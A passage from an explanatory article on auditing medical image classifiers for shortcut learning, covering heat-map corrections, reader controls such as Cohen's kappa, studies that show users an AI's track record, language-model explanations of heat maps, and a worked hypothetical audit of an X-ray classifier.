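A map of each block's contribution to the partial correlation shows where the shortcut probably lies. The researchers used these maps to weaken the suspected regions inside the classifier. The table shows accuracy for whichever combination of sex and label the classifier handled worst. The last column is a control, for which they moved the values in the map to the wrong places.

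| Images and network type | Before | After weakening | With misplaced values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ResNet50 | 20.8% | 74.8% | 21.1% |
| Faces, InceptionV3 | 17.2% | 38.0% | 27.1% |
| Chest X-rays, ResNet50 | 25.9% | 30.3% | 21.2% |
| Chest X-rays, InceptionV3 | 34.6% | 33.4% | 26.1% |

The large improvement for faces supports the map, because the same procedure with misplaced values produced a much smaller improvement. The repair barely worked for the X-rays, where signs of sex seem to be spread over the whole image.

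The shuffling test probably makes the correlations look more certain than they are. Neighbouring blocks tend to get similar scores, especially in coarse Grad-CAM maps. Shuffling breaks up these neighbourhoods, so smooth maps can match by chance more often than shuffled ones do. The comparison with different shares of exceptions is better evidence that OSCAR works.

OSCAR doesn't require anyone to recognise the shortcut in an image, which makes it useful for signs of sex that clinicians cannot see. But someone has to suspect that sex is the shortcut, know the sex of every patient, and have enough exceptions to train a balanced baseline. The images also have to line up, so that a block covers roughly the same part of the body in each. If the attribution method is unfaithful, its errors carry over into the rankings.

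### When exceptions are scarce

Hospitals often lack the data such methods need. Delzer and Bender compared ways of correcting Clever Hans classifiers when there are very few training images and the shortcut is very strongly linked to the label. Most of the methods require labels showing which images contain the shortcut, so the researchers ran them once with the true groups and once with groups found by SpRAy, which clusters similar heat maps. SpRAy performed poorly when the features were complex or the exceptions were very rare. Many of these methods are hard to use because labelling the images by hand is often not feasible.

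Scarce exceptions also make it hard to tell whether a correction worked. Suppose the validation data contain only five X-rays with pneumonia but no tag, and two corrected classifiers would get 60% and 80% of such cases right in the long run. The worse classifier has about a 36% chance of doing at least as well as the better one on those five X-rays. Delzer and Bender found that this shortage made choosing between versions of a classifier, or tuning their settings, unreliable. Explanation-based corrections still generally did better than other corrections, but a developer with so few exceptions may be unable to confirm the benefit.

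### Controls on the reader

Some questions still require a person to look at heat maps, but readers can at least record their expectations first. Before opening the map, a radiologist might outline the lungs and write that at least 60% of the positive score should fall inside them. If the lungs cover 35% of the image and contain 38% of the score, that is little more than an even spread would put there, even if a red patch over one lung looks convincing.

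Recording what the reader expects before they see the map stops them from changing the standard afterwards, but the expectation itself may still be wrong. Pafla and colleagues' study of explanation confirmation bias had no such record.

Another control is to mix in maps from a classifier with random weights, as in the randomisation test. Suppose a reader sees ten pairs of maps and tries to pick the one from the trained classifier in each pair. Guessing gives about a 1% chance of getting nine or more right. A reader who does no better than guessing should not treat a plausible map as evidence that the classifier has learned anything. Success shows only that the maps differ recognisably, perhaps just in how noisy they are.

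Nguyen and colleagues' prominent-object maps, which did not depend on the classifier, served a similar purpose. But each participant saw only one kind of map, so the study doesn't show whether mixing in random maps makes an individual reader more careful.

A hospital can also have several people read the maps independently and measure how far they agree. Raw agreement is misleading when most maps look fine, so researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

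$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two radiologists each approve 90 of 100 maps and give the same verdict on 84. They would agree on about 82 by chance, since $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$. Kappa is only 0.11, so knowing one radiologist's verdict helps little in predicting the other's.

High agreement would show that the verdict does not depend on one person, but colleagues with the same training can share a wrong expectation. Agreement with experts also does not guarantee accuracy. In the skin cancer audit, researchers used kappa to measure how closely each classifier agreed with each dermatologist on which version looked more malignant. Scanoma agreed with the dermatologists best, but other classifiers were better at detecting melanoma.

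### Deciding first and seeing a track record

Users can also commit to a decision before they see the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 people, along with two designs that made users wait for the AI's suggestion or ask for it. Taken together, the three designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than showing explanations did. But the designs that reduced it most got the lowest ratings from users, so they may be hard to introduce. Deciding first also did not improve final accuracy in Xu and colleagues' skin experiments.

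Another approach is to show how often the AI has been right in similar cases. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, tested this with 272 people, who judged from a short table of facts whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. After ten practice cases, each participant judged 40 more, of which the AI got 32 right.

The researchers produced the track record by training a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of simple questions, to predict when the AI would be wrong. Each final branch defined a group of similar people, and participants saw how often the AI had been right about that group.

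| Information shown | Average share correct |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's answer | 79.0% |
| Answer and overall accuracy (80%) | 79.6% |
| Answer and confidence in this case | 82.5% |
| Answer and accuracy in similar cases | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. People shown the track record made about one more correct decision in 40 than people shown only the AI's answer, and those shown the AI's ordinary confidence score did at least as well as those shown the track record.

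The original results do not support the claim in *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), a later article for physicians, that the record is especially valuable when the AI is wrong but confident. In four of the AI's eight errors, the record was misleadingly good, and the odds that participants followed the AI were about 1.9 times as high with the record as with the answer alone. In the other four, the record was rightly poor, and the odds were about 45% lower. The record compares better with the confidence score, which raised the odds of following a confident error by a factor of about 2.8, but the difference between the two was not significant.

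The experiment involved no heat maps or medical images. Even if the benefit carries over to X-rays, a track record would not reveal every shortcut. If the similar cases are earlier X-rays from the same hospital with the same tag, a Clever Hans classifier will have an excellent record on them.

### Explanations written by a language model

Some systems use a language model to interpret heat maps. Kůr, Bajger and colleagues (2025), in *LLEXICORP*, built one on Achtibat and colleagues' method of splitting a heat map by a network's internal channels. For each of the five most relevant channels, a language model looks at pictures that strongly activate the channel and names what they have in common. It then receives the original picture, its heat map for that channel and the classifier's answer, and writes an explanation of how the named pattern contributed to that answer. A final step combines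 the five explanations into a summary.

Twenty-one volunteers rated the texts for eight pictures. In 61% of the ratings, they agreed that the description identified the highlighted areas; in 26% they disagreed, and in 13% they were unsure. Agreement was 85% for the most relevant channel but 52% to 58% for the other four. The volunteers judged whether the text fitted the pictures, which is a test of plausibility. Nobody changed a highlighted area to see whether the classifier responded as the text claimed.

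A poor match can turn into a convincing explanation. In one example, which used a picture of a cheeseburger, the language model labelled a channel "wooden cylindrical objects", based on pictures of items such as matchsticks. The heat map marked some French fries. The language model's explanation was that the channel had responded to the fries because of their similar shape, and that the fries supported the answer because people often eat them with cheeseburgers.

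That may be true, but the instructions encouraged such an answer. The language model was told to look for things that commonly occur together even when the named pattern was missing from the picture, and to accept association with the predicted object as a reason. A developer who wrote stricter instructions might have got a report of a possible fault from the same map.

The system therefore moves the subjective step from the reader to the people who write the instructions and to what the language model has learned about burgers. This helps in some ways because readers can inspect the instructions, which apply equally to every picture. Kůr and colleagues used a 2024 language model, and a newer one might describe the marked areas better. But it would still have to guess whether the classifier used the fries' shape, their colour or something else, unless it could also run tests on the classifier.

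### A worked audit of an X-ray classifier

In a hypothetical case, a hospital is considering a pneumonia classifier that a company trained on X-rays from several other hospitals. On one X-ray, the heat map strongly marks a metal tag from one of those hospitals. An auditor wants to know whether the tag affects the classifier's output.

Before running the test, the auditor writes down the claim and the standard for accepting it. The tag will count as a shortcut if adding it to healthy X-rays makes the classifier label at least 5 percentage points more of them "pneumonia" than adding a blank piece of metal of the same size and brightness does. This prevents the auditor from choosing a convenient threshold after seeing the results.

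The auditor then takes 200 X-rays of people without pneumonia. None has a tag, and the classifier correctly labels all of them healthy. The auditor makes two copies of each, one with the tag in the corner and one with the blank metal in the same place. Two radiologists who do not know the purpose of the test confirm that neither object covers the lungs.

| Added to the X-ray | Average change in log odds | X-rays now called "pneumonia" |
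|---|---|---|
| Hospital tag | +1.8 | 46 of 200 (23%) |
| Blank metal | +0.1 | 3 of 200 (1.5%) |

The difference is 21.5 percentage points, well above the standard. An increase of 1.8 in the log odds multiplies the odds by about 6. This would raise a patient's probability of pneumonia from 20% to about 60%, but from 5% to only about 24%. The tag can therefore affect every X-ray but change the answer for fewer than a quarter of them.

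The auditor compares the two copies of each X-ray to check whether chance could explain the result. The tag alone changed the answer for 44 X-rays, the blank metal alone changed it for one, and both changed it for two. If the tag and the blank metal were equally likely to be the one that changed the answer, the probability of a split of at least 44 to 1 in the tag's favour would be far less than one in a billion.

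The auditor also runs the test in reverse on 100 correctly classified, tagged X-rays of patients with pneumonia. Covering the tag changes 30 answers to "healthy", and covering an equal area in the opposite corner changes two. The classifier therefore misses some real cases when the tag is absent, as it would be at this hospital.

The hospital now knows how much the tag matters, but its staff still have to judge whether the classifier may use it. The tag might come from a portable machine that the other hospital reserves for its sickest patients. It would then carry information about pneumonia there, but it carries none at the new hospital, so the staff reject the classifier or ask the company to correct it and repeat the test.

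If the tag had changed four answers and the blank metal had changed three, the auditor would have treated the map as a false alarm about this tag. The classifier could still be using a different shortcut, and the auditor would have to suspect it before testing for it.
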